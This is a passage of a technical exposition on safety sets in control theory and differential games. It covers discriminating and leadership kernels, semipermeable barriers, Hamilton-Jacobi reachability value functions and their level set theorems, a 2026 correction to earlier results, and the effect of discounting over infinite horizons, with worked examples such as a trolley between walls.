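Ursule wins from every other state in K. She has a non-anticipative strategy that takes the state more than some fixed distance outside K before some fixed time, whatever Victor does. Every state in K therefore belongs to exactly one of the two players' victory sets.

Cardaliaguet describes the player with the non-anticipative strategy as having a spy. If the spy works for Ursule, Victor can't always keep the state in a discriminating domain, but for any time T and any distance ε > 0, he can keep it within ε of the domain until T. The line with |d| ≤ 0.5, whose kernel is the single state 0, shows why both T and ε are needed. With a spy, Victor can play u = -d and stay at 0 forever. Without one, he can't keep Ursule from moving the point a little. Once it is 0.001 away from 0, she can cancel his entire push, and the point leaves K after about 6.9 units of time. Victor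 can delay the exit by reacting faster, but he can't prevent it.

The strategy-based definition of the leadership kernel contains the same T and ε. Crück calls this definition cumbersome but says it is the only one with good mathematical properties in general. An engineer who wants a guarantee for all time should therefore not rely on a kernel so thin that Victor needs to match d exactly.

The Soviet mathematicians Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin used a different method, known as extremal aiming, to make positional strategies work. Victor observes the state at separate decision times, holds his control constant between them, and lets the intervals shrink. *A strategy-based proof of the existence of the value* (Maldonado López and Oliu-Barton, 2012) uses a version of this method. At each decision time, Victor finds a point w of the set D nearest to the current state x. He then chooses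 the u that minimises max over d of ⟨x - w, f(x, u, d)⟩, the worst outward component along the proximal normal x - w, without knowing which d Ursule will choose.

Over a time interval of fixed length, the final distance from D is at most a constant times the square root of the longest step. The proof compares the real trajectory with an imagined one in which Victor replies to Ursule and so stays near D. Under Isaacs' condition, the choice Victor makes without knowing d is as good, to first order, as a reply to d, and this bounds the gap between the two trajectories. Under that condition, positional and non-anticipative strategies give Victor the same victory set, the discriminating kernel.

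### The barrier

For the trolley without a disturbance, no trajectory could enter the kernel through the curved part of its boundary. With two players, whether the state can cross depends on both. Isaacs called a surface *semipermeable* if one player can prevent the state from crossing it in one direction and the other can prevent it from crossing in the opposite direction.

Put the trolley in a wind, so that p' = v and v' = u + d, with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.2. Victor can count on a deceleration of only 0.8, so he needs a distance of v²/1.6 to stop. The upper curve of the kernel moves from p + v²/2 = 1 to p + v²/1.6 = 1. At p = 0, the highest safe speed falls from about 1.41 to about 1.26. The outward normal on the new curve is (1, v/0.8), and its inner product with the velocity is

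v + (u + d)v/0.8.

If Victor brakes fully, with u = -1, the product is at most 0 for every d, so the state can't cross outwards. If Ursule holds d = 0.2, the product is at least 0 for every u, so the state can't cross inwards. When both do this, the state slides along the curve until the trolley comes to rest at the wall.

In still air, d is 0 and full braking gives the product -v/4, so the state moves into the interior. A state outside a discriminating kernel is therefore not necessarily lost. At p = 0 and v = 1.3, which is outside the new kernel, Victor can no longer guarantee safety, but without wind he can stop the trolley at p = 0.845, well short of the wall.

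Cardaliaguet proved that this behaviour is general. Take any point on the boundary of Disc(K) that lies in the interior of K. If the boundary is smooth there, its outward normal n satisfies

max over d of min over u of ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ = 0,

which is Isaacs' equation for a semipermeable surface. Where the boundary has corners, a pair of inequalities replaces the equation, one for the proximal normals that point out of the kernel and one for those that point into it from outside.

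He also proved that if play starts on the barrier and Victor uses a strategy that keeps the state in the kernel forever, then for some period of time Ursule can keep the state as close to the barrier as she likes. The theorems do not cover the parts of the kernel's boundary that lie on the boundary of K. At the right-hand wall, for example, a trolley with v < 0 moves into the interior whatever the wind does.

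*Semipermeable surfaces for non-smooth differential inclusions* (Leśniewski and Rzeżuchowski, 2006) gives a one-player example of a barrier with a corner. A point in the plane can move with any velocity in the disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). The lower half-plane is a viability domain, since the velocity (1, 0) runs along its edge, and so is the left half-plane. Each has a semipermeable boundary, and so does their union, which has a corner at the origin. Their intersection, the lower left quadrant, doesn't have a semipermeable boundary. Every available velocity increases the sum of the two coordinates at a positive minimum rate, so every trajectory leaves the quadrant and its viability kernel is empty. An engineer who computes safe sets for two constraints separately therefore can't simply intersect them to get a safe set for both.

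Isaacs and his successors built barriers out of optimal trajectories and then had to verify that the enclosed set was the victory set. Cardaliaguet and colleagues compute the discriminating kernel without finding any trajectories. They tried their algorithm on a game related to Isaacs's parking-lot game, in which the driver catches the pedestrian by coming within a distance of 1.5. When the car's turning radius is 4, the pedestrian is safe at some positions on the edge of the capture region. When the radius is 2, the kernel no longer touches that region, so the pedestrian has to keep a greater distance from the car on every side.

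## When is the kernel a sublevel set of a Hamilton-Jacobi value function?

Viability theory recognises a safe set by the velocities available at its boundary. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives every state a score instead, and the safe set should consist of the states whose score is at most zero. Suppose first that there is no disturbance and that the system runs only until a finite time T, the *horizon*. The score is the value function

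V(x, T) = inf over u(·) of max over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h(x(t)),

where x(·) is the trajectory from x under the control signal u(·). The maximum picks out the worst moment of a trajectory. The infimum is the lowest such worst value that the control can approach, though there may be no single signal that attains it.

A trajectory stays in K until time T exactly when its maximum is at most zero. One would therefore expect V(x, T) ≤ 0 to pick out the *finite-horizon viability kernel* Viab_T(K), the set of states from which some control signal keeps the system in K until T. (Aubin calls it the T-viability kernel in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*.)

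For the point on the line, with x' = x + u, |u| ≤ 1/2 and h(x) = |x| - 1, the value function has a formula. If |x| ≤ 1/2, the control can hold the point where it is, so the worst moment is the start and V = |x| - 1. From further out, the best effort is a full push towards 0, which gives

V(x, T) = (|x| - 1/2)eᵀ - 1/2.

This is zero at |x| = 1/2 + e⁻ᵀ/2. The set where V ≤ 0 is [-1, 1] for T = 0, about [-0.684, 0.684] for T = 1 and about [-0.525, 0.525] for T = 3. It shrinks towards the kernel [-1/2, 1/2] as T grows. For every finite T it is larger than the kernel, so it is an outer approximation of the set that is safe for all time.

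### Deriving the equation

Few systems allow such a formula. For the others, V has to come from a partial differential equation. Let a short time δ pass. The worst moment falls either within that time or after it, so

V(x, T) = inf over u(·) of max{ max over 0 ≤ t ≤ δ of h(x(t)), V(x(δ), T - δ) }.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Equations for Two Classes of State-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Lee and Tomlin, 2021) proves this step for a larger class of games, in which costs may also accumulate during the game. Now suppose V is differentiable at (x, T).

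If V(x, T) > h(x), the worst moment still lies ahead. For small δ the first entry of the maximum is then too small to matter, and V(x, T) is the infimum of V(x(δ), T - δ). To first order,

V(x(δ), T - δ) = V(x, T) + δ(⟨∇V, f(x, u)⟩ - ∂V/∂T).

Subtracting V(x, T), dividing by δ and letting δ go to zero gives

-∂V/∂T + H(x, ∇V) = 0, with H(x, p) = min over u of ⟨p, f(x, u)⟩.

The function H, called the *Hamiltonian*, is the minimum from the normal test for viability, with the gradient of V in place of the normal.

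If V(x, T) = h(x), the control can prevent things from getting worse than they are now. The infimum of V(x(δ), T - δ) is then at most V(x, T), and the same expansion gives -∂V/∂T + H(x, ∇V) ≤ 0. Since V(x, T) is never less than h(x), one equation covers both cases:

max{ h(x) - V, -∂V/∂T + H(x, ∇V) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = h(x).

On the line, the first entry is zero at x = 0.3 because V = h there. The second entry is 0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2. At x = 0.8, the second entry is zero because ∂V/∂T and H both equal 0.3eᵀ.

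The score must depend on the whole trajectory, not just its end. Suppose the trolley between two walls starts at p = 0 with v = 1.5 and brakes fully. It passes through the right-hand wall at t = 1, turns round at p = 1.125, comes back through the wall at t = 2 and returns to p = 0 at t = 3. A score based only on the state at T = 3 would count this as a success.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, deal with the problem by giving the opponent a brake on time. The opponent may multiply the velocity by any factor between 0 and 1, and so can freeze the trolley at p = 1.125, where h = 0.125. Only the final state then needs a score. Since the largest value of μH for μ between 0 and 1 is max{0, H}, the equation becomes

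∂V/∂T = max{0, H(x, ∇V)}, with V(x, 0) = h(x).

This form has the same solution as the earlier one if neither the law of motion nor K changes over time. An older formulation by Mitchell and Tomlin solved the equation first and then took the worst value over time. It ran well on a computer but was unsound for some non-convex problems.

### What counts as a solution

The value function usually has kinks. On the line, for example, its slope jumps from 1 to eᵀ at x = 1/2. Ignoring the equation at kinks would allow false solutions. Suppose a disturbance moves a point by x' = d with |d| ≤ 1, and let h(x) = -1 - |x|, which is never positive, so that every state is safe. The Hamiltonian is |p|, and the true value function never exceeds -1. But W(x, T) = -1 - |x| + T has the right initial values and satisfies the equation everywhere except at x = 0. Once T exceeds 1, W is positive near 0, so using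 it would misclassify safe states as unsafe. A *viscosity solution* must also pass a test at its kinks, which uses the derivatives of any smooth function φ that touches the solution there. With these derivatives, the left-hand side of the equation must be at least zero if φ touches from above, and at most zero if φ touches from below. W fails this test because φ = -1 + T touches it from above at x = 0, where the left-hand side is max{-T, -1}, which is negative. Under the usual conditions on f and h, such as boundedness and Lipschitz continuity, the value function is the only viscosity solution.

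Solving the equation therefore gives V. A further argument, called a *level set theorem*, is needed to show that the control can succeed from exactly the states where V ≤ 0.

### The proof without a disturbance

Assume that f is continuous, Lipschitz in x and of linear growth, that the velocities available at each state form a convex and compact set, and that h is continuous. Then Viab_T(K) is the set of states x where V(x, T) ≤ 0. The proof has three steps.

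1. Let x belong to Viab_T(K). Some control signal keeps h(x(t)) ≤ 0 until T, so the infimum over all signals is at most zero.
2. Let V(x, T) < 0. By the definition of an infimum, some signal has a negative maximum, and its trajectory stays in K.
3. Let V(x, T) = 0. For every n there is a signal whose maximum is at most 1/n, but perhaps none whose maximum is at most 0. As in the proof that the kernel is closed, the convexity and compactness of the velocity sets let a subsequence of the corresponding trajectories converge uniformly on [0, T] to a trajectory of the system. Because h is continuous, h is at most zero all along it, so x belongs to Viab_T(K).

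Only step 3 needs the set of trajectories to be compact, and it concerns only states whose value is exactly zero. The earlier example, with x' equal to -1 or +1, y' = x² and K the rectangle |x| ≤ 1, -1 ≤ y ≤ 0, shows how this step can fail without compactness. From (0, 0), swings in x of size 1/n raise y by at most T/n² before time T, so the value there is 0. But every trajectory from (0, 0) leaves K at once, so the set where V ≤ 0 contains an unsafe state. The set where V < 0 still contains only states that are safe up to time T, because step 2 did not use convexity.

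Viab_T(K) is also the set of states for which the longest time the control can stay in K is at least T. Methods based on a *stationary* Hamilton-Jacobi equation, one without a time variable, compute this longest time as a function of the state. Mitchell and colleagues object that this function may jump at the edge of the safe set, where accuracy matters most, and that it is constant on the safe side. Both problems occur for the trolley at p = 0. Under full braking, the trolley hits the wall after about 1.41 units of time if v is just above √2, but never hits it if v = √2. The longest time therefore jumps from 1.41 to infinity and stays infinite at all lower speeds. For a long enough horizon, V at p = 0 is v²/2 - 1 for v ≥ 0, which passes through zero without a jump and measures how much room is left at lower speeds.

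### One value for each order of play

With a disturbance there are two value functions, because it matters whether Victor, who chooses u, can respond to Ursule, who chooses d, or the other way round. Write J for the maximum of h(x(t)) over 0 ≤ t ≤ T. If Victor may respond, he picks a non-anticipative strategy β, and the value is

V_disc(x, T) = inf over β of sup over d(·) of J.

If Ursule may respond, she picks a non-anticipative strategy γ, and the value is

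V_lead(x, T) = sup over γ of inf over u(·) of J.

Both satisfy the equation derived above, with different Hamiltonians:

H_disc(x, p) = max over d of min over u of ⟨p, f(x, u, d)⟩,

H_lead(x, p) = min over u of max over d of ⟨p, f(x, u, d)⟩.

The order of operations looks reversed between each value and its Hamiltonian. *Remarks and Errata* (2019), a supplement to an earlier paper by Kostas Margellos and John Lygeros, explains why. In V_disc, Victor commits to his strategy before the game begins, but at each instant Ursule moves first and Victor responds according to that strategy. The Hamiltonian describes a single instant, so the maximum over her moves comes first.

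The two Hamiltonians are the ones in the two normal tests, so *Remarks and Errata* matches V_disc to the discriminating kernel and V_lead to the leadership kernel. The controller does at least as well when it can respond to the disturbance, so V_disc ≤ V_lead. Under Isaacs' condition, the Hamiltonians are equal, so the values are too.

In the earlier game x' = (u - d)² with K = (-∞, 0] and h(x) = x, the values V_disc(x, T) = x and V_lead(x, T) = x + T differ by T. Their zero sublevel sets are therefore (-∞, 0] and (-∞, -T].

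Many papers call the two values "lower" and "upper", but which is which depends on the sign of h. Here Victor minimises, so V_disc is the lower value. Bansal and colleagues let the control maximise its distance from the unsafe set, and their lower value, in which the disturbance responds, corresponds to V_lead with the sign reversed. A reader who matches the values by name without checking the players' roles will give the advantage to the wrong player.

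### What standard reachability computes

In the standard formulation, from Mitchell and colleagues, the disturbance can respond to the control. They want the computed set to contain all the unsafe states, so they would rather overestimate it than underestimate it. Their intended controllers use only the state, but a game restricted to such feedback is hard to turn into an equation. A non-anticipative strategy gives the disturbance all the information that feedback would, plus the control's current action, so the computed unsafe set is at least as large as the one for feedback controllers. Bansal and colleagues add that this formulation makes sense even when the real disturbance is wind that cannot react to the pilot, because one of the possible winds will happen to be the worst for whatever the pilot does.

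Standard reachability thus gives a finite-horizon version of the leadership kernel. Mitchell and colleagues describe the discriminating kernels of viability theory as an equivalent formulation, and Mitchell's *Eulerian Approaches to Backward Reachability* (2008) lists viability kernels and two kinds of Hamilton-Jacobi method as "theoretically equivalent". The equivalence holds under Isaacs' condition, with some care at the boundary, but it fails in the (u - d)² game, where the error grows with the horizon. The Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the disturbance's advantage as small and the unsafe set as slightly more conservative, which also understates the effect in a game like that one.

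The error is at least on the safe side for an engineer who uses V_lead, but it may not be for one who uses V_disc with a controller that cannot measure d. *Remarks and Errata* points out that the set where V_disc ≤ 0 contains every state from which feedback succeeds, but may also contain states from which it fails.

Letting the disturbance respond has a drawback even when the order of moves makes no difference. Mitchell and colleagues note that it treats an unknown constant, such as the mass of a vehicle, as a quantity that an opponent may change abruptly at any moment, which can be far too pessimistic. The mass on a spring in the previous section was safe for every constant stiffness but unsafe once Ursule could vary the stiffness.

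Mitchell and colleagues' main example, a collision between two aircraft at a fixed altitude, satisfies Isaacs' condition. Each aircraft flies at constant speed and chooses its turn rate, one to escape and the other to collide. The two turn rates appear in separate terms of the equations of relative motion, so both orders of play give the same value. Mitchell and colleagues applied the method to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic centre in Oakland, California, where controllers must keep aircraft five nautical miles apart. It detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

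### States with value exactly zero

Even when V_disc = V_lead, whether Victor can stay in K may depend on which player can respond to the other's input. *Remarks and Errata* takes an example from Cardaliaguet, with x' = u + d, both inputs in [-1, 1] and K = {0}. With h(x) = |x|, both values equal |x| for every horizon, so they are zero at x = 0. If Victor can respond, he plays u = -d and stays at 0. If Ursule can respond, she plays d = u when u is nonzero and d = 1 when u = 0. The velocity is then 2u or 1, never 0, so the state leaves K whatever Victor does. The most he can do is keep it close to 0 by choosing a very small nonzero u.

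The strategy-based definition of the leadership kernel requires that, for every ε > 0, the state can be kept within ε of K until T. If h is the distance to K, this is equivalent to V_lead ≤ 0. Cardaliaguet's definition of a win for Ursule includes the same margin, so a win for a given horizon means V_lead > 0. Definitions with this margin match the value function without a limiting argument about her strategies.

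Definitions without a margin need a convexity condition. Suppose Victor may respond and V_disc(x, T) = 0. For every ε > 0 he has a strategy that keeps h at or below ε, but he needs a single strategy that keeps it at or below 0. The proof in *Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation for Reach–Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2011) missed this difficulty. It assumed that every strategy fails by some margin δ, then chose a strategy with tolerance ε = δ/2 to get a contradiction. But δ depends on the strategy, which depends on ε, so the choice is circular. *Remarks and Errata* repairs the proof by assuming that for each fixed d, the velocities Victor can produce form a convex and compact set. A sequence of ever better strategies then has a limit, as in step 3 above. *Remarks and Errata* also notes that the 2005 paper of Mitchell and colleagues omits the convexity condition.

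### The 2026 correction

Hirsch and colleagues returned to the problem in July 2026. Two of them, Jaime Fisac and Claire Tomlin, had co-written work that the new paper corrects. They consider the standard game, in which the horizon is finite and Ursule may respond, and allow a general rule for what counts as failure. Let F be the set of failed trajectories, and let J be a bounded, continuous score for trajectories with J ≥ 0 exactly on F. With the signs used here, the corrected theorem reads:

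- Ursule has a non-anticipative strategy that forces a failure, whatever Victor does, exactly from the states where V_lead ≥ 0.
- Victor can answer every such strategy with a control signal that avoids failure exactly from the states where V_lead < 0.

Besides the usual regularity of f, the theorem needs two conditions that earlier versions often lacked. First, for each state x and control u, the velocities f(x, u, d) over all permitted d must form a convex set. This holds automatically if d enters the law of motion linearly and the set of permitted d is convex. Second, F must be closed, so that a uniform limit of failed trajectories is also a failure. Obstacles that Victor has to avoid should therefore be closed sets, so that touching the edge counts as a collision, and targets he has to reach should be open, so that touching the edge does not count as an arrival.

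Hirsch and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. Both use the same law of motion in the plane,

x₁' = u + d, x₂' = 1,

and both start at (0, -T). The point then reaches the height x₂ = 0 exactly at time T, and all that matters is whether x₁ is zero at that moment.

**Avoiding a point when the velocities are not convex.** The obstacle is the origin. Victor may choose any u in [-1, 1], but Ursule may choose only d = -1 or d = 1. By always pushing x₁ back towards 0, she can bring the state as close to the origin as she likes. The value at the starting point (0, -T) is therefore zero, so this point is unsafe according to the 2005 theorem.

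Victor can always miss the origin. He starts with u = 0, so the horizontal velocity is -1 or 1 and x₁ cannot stay at 0 until time T. Once x₁ is positive, he switches to u = 1. Then u + d is at least 0, so x₁ cannot decrease and the point passes the origin on the right. If x₁ becomes negative instead, he switches to u = -1 and the point passes on the left.

The origin also has value zero, and a point that starts there has already failed. Victor therefore wins from some states with value zero and loses from others, so neither V_lead < 0 nor V_lead ≤ 0 describes his safe set exactly. If Ursule could choose every d between -1 and 1, she would play d = -u and hold x₁ at 0. In deriving their equations, Lee and Tomlin assume that the velocities of both players together form a convex set. This example satisfies that assumption, since u + d takes every value from -2 to 2, so the assumption is not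 enough to make either description exact.

**Reaching a closed target.** Now both players may choose any value in [-1, 1], and Victor wants to hit the origin. The convexity condition holds, but the target, a single point, is closed. Ursule watches how Victor begins and plays d = 1 for the rest of the game if there are arbitrarily short initial periods over which the average of u is at least zero. Otherwise she plays d = -1.

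Suppose she plays d = 1, and take one of those initial periods, of length s. During it x₁ rises by at least s, and afterwards u + 1 is never negative, so x₁ is still at least s at time T and the point misses the origin on the right. If she plays d = -1, it misses on the left in the same way. But Victor can make the miss as small as he likes by playing u = 1 for a very short time s and u = -1 from then on, which brings him within 2s of the target. The value at (0, -T) is therefore zero, even though he cannot hit the target from there. The value is also zero at the origin, where he is already at the target.

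The proof of the corrected theorem extends step 3 to strategies. The difficult case is again V_lead = 0, where Ursule has strategies that come arbitrarily close to forcing a failure but needs one that actually forces it. For each of Victor's control signals, convexity makes the set of trajectories she can produce compact. A strategy for Ursule picks one trajectory from each of these sets, so it corresponds to a point in their product. This product is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, even if it has infinitely many factors, and the strategies that do not use future information form a closed subset of it. Hence a best such strategy exists, and because F is closed, it produces a failure against every control signal. Ursule still has to recover a disturbance from each trajectory. Where several values of d give the same velocity, she uses a fixed tie-breaking rule, which keeps her strategy non-anticipative.

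The correction amends two earlier results. It adds the convexity condition to the theorem in Mitchell and colleagues' 2005 paper that identifies the unsafe set with a sublevel set. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014; published in conference proceedings in 2015) uses closed targets and the non-strict inequality for both orders of play. The reaching example contradicts the paper's proposition when the defender may respond. When the attacker may respond, the new theorem with the roles exchanged supports the closed target, provided that the attacker's velocities form a convex set.

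Hirsch and colleagues write that these issues should not be of immediate concern to practitioners, and the examples support this. The disagreements are only about states whose value is exactly zero, which usually form a thin surface that no numerical solver can resolve. To exploit the difference, a player must switch infinitely fast or reply exactly to the other's move. The 2005 aircraft example also satisfies the missing convexity condition, because the pursuer may choose any turn rate in an interval and that rate enters the law of motion linearly.

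An engineer can avoid this issue by approving only states with V < 0, or better, V ≤ -ε for some small margin ε. These states are safe up to time T for the order of play used to define V, with no convexity condition. However, h must be negative somewhere in K. The plain distance to K is zero throughout K, so with that choice V could never be negative and no state would be approved. The *signed distance* avoids this problem when K has an interior, because it is negative there, with magnitude equal to the distance to the boundary.

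The table lists the states from which Victor can stay within the limits until T. "Allowed" means he may touch the edge h = 0, so the permitted set is h ≤ 0, which is closed. "Failure" means he may not touch it, so the permitted set is h < 0, which is open.

| Who may respond | States with h = 0 | Victor's safe set | Velocities that must be convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | Allowed | V ≤ 0 | Victor's |
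| No disturbance | Failure | V < 0 | None |
| Victor | Allowed | V_disc ≤ 0 | Victor's, for each d |
| Victor | Failure | V_disc < 0, perhaps with some states where V_disc = 0 | No exact rule |
| Ursule | Allowed | V_lead < 0, perhaps with some states where V_lead = 0 | No exact rule |
| Ursule | Failure | V_lead < 0 | Ursule's, for each u |

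## What happens when the time horizon becomes infinite?

Engineers usually want the viability kernel, the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. Under mild conditions, the finite-horizon sets computed from V(x, T) converge to this kernel from outside as T grows, so the set for a large T may still include states outside the kernel. The value function may also become discontinuous in the limit.

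### How the sets shrink

A trajectory that stays in K until time 5 also stays in K until time 3. The finite-horizon kernels therefore shrink or stay the same as T grows, and each contains the viability kernel. On the line, the upper endpoint of the horizon-T kernel is 1/2 + e⁻ᵀ/2, so no state above 1/2 belongs to all of these sets.

Under the assumptions of the viability theorem, the intersection of all finite-horizon kernels is the viability kernel. If x belongs to every finite-horizon kernel, then for each n some trajectory from x stays in K until time n. As in the proof that the kernel is closed, compactness gives a trajectory from x that never leaves K. Aubin uses the same compactness to show that, from a given state in K, some trajectory stays in K for as long as any trajectory can.

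Without compactness, a system may be able to survive for any finite time but not forever. For example, a machine that can charge its battery at any finite rate during the first hour, and then uses one unit of charge per hour, can store enough to run until any given time T. But every charge is finite, so the machine always stops eventually.

How large T must be for the horizon-T kernel to equal the viability kernel depends on the system. For the trolley between two walls, T = 2 is enough. If the trolley is at p, moving right and too fast to stop, it hits the wall in less than √(2(1 - p)) units of time, which is at most 2. On the line, no finite T is enough. For bounded K, Aubin proves that if M is a closed and bounded set of states outside the viability kernel, there is a single deadline by which every trajectory from M has been outside K. So if the viability kernel is non-empty, the horizon-T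 kernel is as close to it as we like for large enough T, but the theorem does not give a value for T.

A finite-horizon kernel that barely changes as the horizon grows may still be far from the viability kernel. Let x' = 0.001 on K = [0, 1], with no control. The finite-horizon kernel loses only 0.001 of its length for each unit of time added to the horizon, yet every trajectory eventually leaves K, so the viability kernel is empty. But if the kernels for two different horizons are exactly equal, they are the viability kernel. Suppose the kernels for T = 3 and T = 4 are the same set D. From any state in D, some trajectory stays in K for four units of time. After one unit, it will stay in K for three more, so its state is in D again and the same argument applies. The control can therefore keep the state in D forever.

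### A jump at the edge

On the line, V(x, T) = (|x| - 1/2)eᵀ - 1/2 outside the kernel. The slope is eᵀ, which is about 20 at T = 3 and about 22,000 at T = 10. As T grows, the value at x = 1/2 stays at -1/2, while the value at every x > 1/2 goes to infinity. Programs often cap h at a constant. With a cap of 1, the limit is finite but still jumps from -1/2 to 1 at the edge of the kernel. From here on, V(x) without a T means this limit.

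The set where V(x) ≤ 0 is exactly the kernel, but V is not zero anywhere on its boundary. A safety margin in V therefore does little to compensate for a finite horizon. If an engineer approves only states with V(x, 3) ≤ -0.1, the approved set ends at 0.520 instead of 0.525, which is still outside the kernel. The margin recommended in the previous section handles borderline cases at a given horizon but does not make the set safe for all time.

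Not every system has such a jump. If the trolley starts at p = 0 just above the highest safe speed, it goes slightly past the wall before it turns round, so its worst value of h is only slightly positive. On the line, by contrast, a point that starts just outside the kernel eventually goes as far out as any other point that starts outside it, but takes longer.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2018) note in *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* that a jump in V may make the solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation non-unique, and that convergence proofs for numerical methods usually require a continuous solution. In the line example with h capped at 1, V(x, T) converges to V(x) at every state, but for every T there are states just outside the kernel where the error is close to 1.5. Any continuous approximation of V, such as an interpolated grid, must have errors of about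 0.75 or more near the kernel's edge. The approximation may still cross zero in the right place, but a small average error does not guarantee this.

### Too many solutions

If V no longer changes with T, the time derivative drops out of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and leaves the stationary equation

max{ h(x) - V(x), H(x, ∇V) } = 0.

The initial condition V(x, 0) = h(x) also drops out, and without it the equation has many solutions. If a constant c is at least as large as the maximum of h, then h - c is never positive. Since H(x, 0) = 0, the constant function c solves the equation. If c is positive, every state is unsafe according to this solution. The larger of V(x) and c is also a solution for any constant c, so there are solutions between V and the constant ones.

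The smallest solution describes the kernel. To see this without a disturbance, let W be any *lower semicontinuous* solution, meaning that its value at a point is never above the limit of its values at nearby points. The equation requires W ≥ h. It also requires H(x, ∇W) ≤ 0, so from each state x there is a trajectory along which W never increases. Along this trajectory h never exceeds W(x), so V(x) ≤ W(x). Aubin makes this precise by proving that V is the smallest lower semicontinuous function that is at least h and that, from every state, never increases along at least one trajectory.

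For any other solution W, the set where W ≤ 0 lies inside the kernel, and the control can keep the state in that set forever. However, the set may be empty.

Which solution a program finds can depend on where it starts. A common method, value iteration, takes a short time step δ and repeatedly replaces V with

max{ h(x), min over u of V(x + δf(x, u)) }.

If the program starts from h, the values rise towards the smallest solution of the discretised equation. If it starts from a constant c above the maximum of h, the values stay at c. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) points out that this dependence on the starting values is a practical drawback when engineers learn the law of motion from data. After each small change to the model, the program has to start again from h, even if the previous solution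 is almost right.

### What discounting does

Discounting gives later events less weight, which makes the solution unique. A step of an iteration is a *contraction* if it multiplies the distance between any two functions by at most a fixed factor κ < 1, where distance means the largest difference at any state. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and the iteration converges to it from every starting function. The step above is not a contraction, since it leaves the distance between two large constant functions unchanged. Multiplying V(x + δf(x, u)) by e^(-λδ) in that step, with a *discount rate* λ > 0, makes it a contraction with κ = e^(-λδ).

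A contraction also provides a stopping rule. The distance from the current function to the fixed point is at most the size of the next change divided by 1 - κ. Without a discount, a small change does not guarantee that the fixed point is close, as in the example of the slowly shrinking interval. The meaning of the fixed point depends on what the discount multiplies.

**Discounting h.** Xue and colleagues multiply h itself by the discount. If Victor may respond to Ursule, the value is

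V_λ(x) = inf over β of sup over d(·) of sup over t ≥ 0 of e^(-λt)h(x(t)).

Because h is bounded, e^(-λt)h(x(t)) tends to zero on every trajectory, so V_λ is never negative. The safe set is exactly the set where V_λ = 0. Xue and colleagues define a state as safe if, for every horizon T and every ε > 0, Victor has a strategy that keeps h at or below ε until T. From any other state, Ursule can force h above some ε before some time T, so V_λ is at least e^(-λT)ε, which is positive. They prove the same result for the order of play in which Ursule responds. The two safe sets are equal under Isaacs' condition.

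V_λ identifies the correct kernel for every positive λ, but it is zero throughout the kernel. It therefore doesn't show how much room is left, whereas on the line V is -0.7 at x = 0.3 and -0.5 at x = 0.5. The gradient of V_λ is also zero inside the kernel, so it can't be used to choose a control there.

Outside the kernel, V_λ can be very close to zero. If h has a cap of 1 and λ ≤ 1, the value on the line is

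V_λ(x) = ((|x| - 1/2)/1.5)^λ for 1/2 < |x| ≤ 2.

At the lost state 0.51, this is about 0.61 for λ = 0.1 but 0.0067 for λ = 1. A program has to test for zero within some tolerance, and with a tolerance of 0.01 and λ = 1, this state would pass the test. The stopping rule doesn't help, because it bounds the error in V_λ but doesn't distinguish a small positive value from zero. If the iteration starts from zero and stops after a time T, its exact zero set is again the horizon-T kernel.

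The formula also contradicts a lemma by Xue and colleagues that V_λ is always locally Lipschitz, because for λ < 1 the slope of V_λ is infinite at the edge of the kernel. Their proof bounds the slope by a constant that grows as the permitted error shrinks, so it gives no bound in the limit. V_λ is still continuous, which is enough for uniqueness among bounded solutions.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, study the mirror-image problem, in which the control tries to reach a target where a function g is negative. The value is the smallest discounted g along the best trajectory. They prove that the corresponding operator is a contraction and that discounting preserves the meaning of the value's sign. At an infinite horizon, however, their general description of the reachable states as those with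 V ≤ 0 needs the strict inequality V < 0, because states that cannot reach the target have value zero and V ≤ 0 therefore holds everywhere.

**Shifting h before discounting.** Akametalu and colleagues wanted the discount to make late failures count for less without making late successes count for more. With h between -L and L, they add L before discounting, so that the discounted quantity is never negative, and subtract L afterwards. In this report's signs, and without a disturbance, their value is

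W_λ(x) = inf over u(·) of sup over t ≥ 0 of e^(-λt)(h(x(t)) + L) - L.

Discounting cannot increase a non-negative number, so W_λ ≤ V. The set where W_λ ≤ 0 is therefore an outer approximation of the kernel.

An inner approximation requires more information. Suppose that from every lost state, under optimal play, the worst moment comes no later than some time τ. At that moment h is at least zero, so W_λ is at least e^(-λτ)L - L. Every state with

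W_λ(x) < -L(1 - e^(-λτ))

is therefore safe. Between this level and zero, W_λ does not decide whether a state is safe. Akametalu and colleagues state that no particular level of their value function characterises the reachable set.

They tested both levels on a system like the trolley, with position between 0 and 4, speed at most 3 and acceleration at most 2. With τ = 2, the exact safe set lay between the two level curves, which fit it more tightly for λ = 0.1 than for λ = 0.2. Value iteration started from zero came within 0.0003 of the solution found from the usual starting function. On the line, by contrast, no finite τ exists, because a point starting at a distance s outside the kernel reaches the cap on h only after ln(1.5/s) units of time, which grows without limit as s approaches zero.

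The table shows the right-hand end of the approved set on the line, for which the correct value is 0.5. Here h is capped at 1 and L is 1. The last column gives the simulated time after which the contraction guarantees that the iteration error has fallen by a factor of 100.

| Discount rate λ | Approve V_λ ≤ 0.01 | Approve W_λ ≤ 0 | Time for a 100-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 46 |
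| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.515 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.641 | 1 | 2.3 |

For λ ≥ 1, the set where W_λ ≤ 0 is all of K, so it excludes no states in K. The first-column entries shown as 0.500 are also slightly too large, by an amount too small to show at three decimals. A lower discount rate gives a more accurate set but slower convergence. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off for learned value functions.

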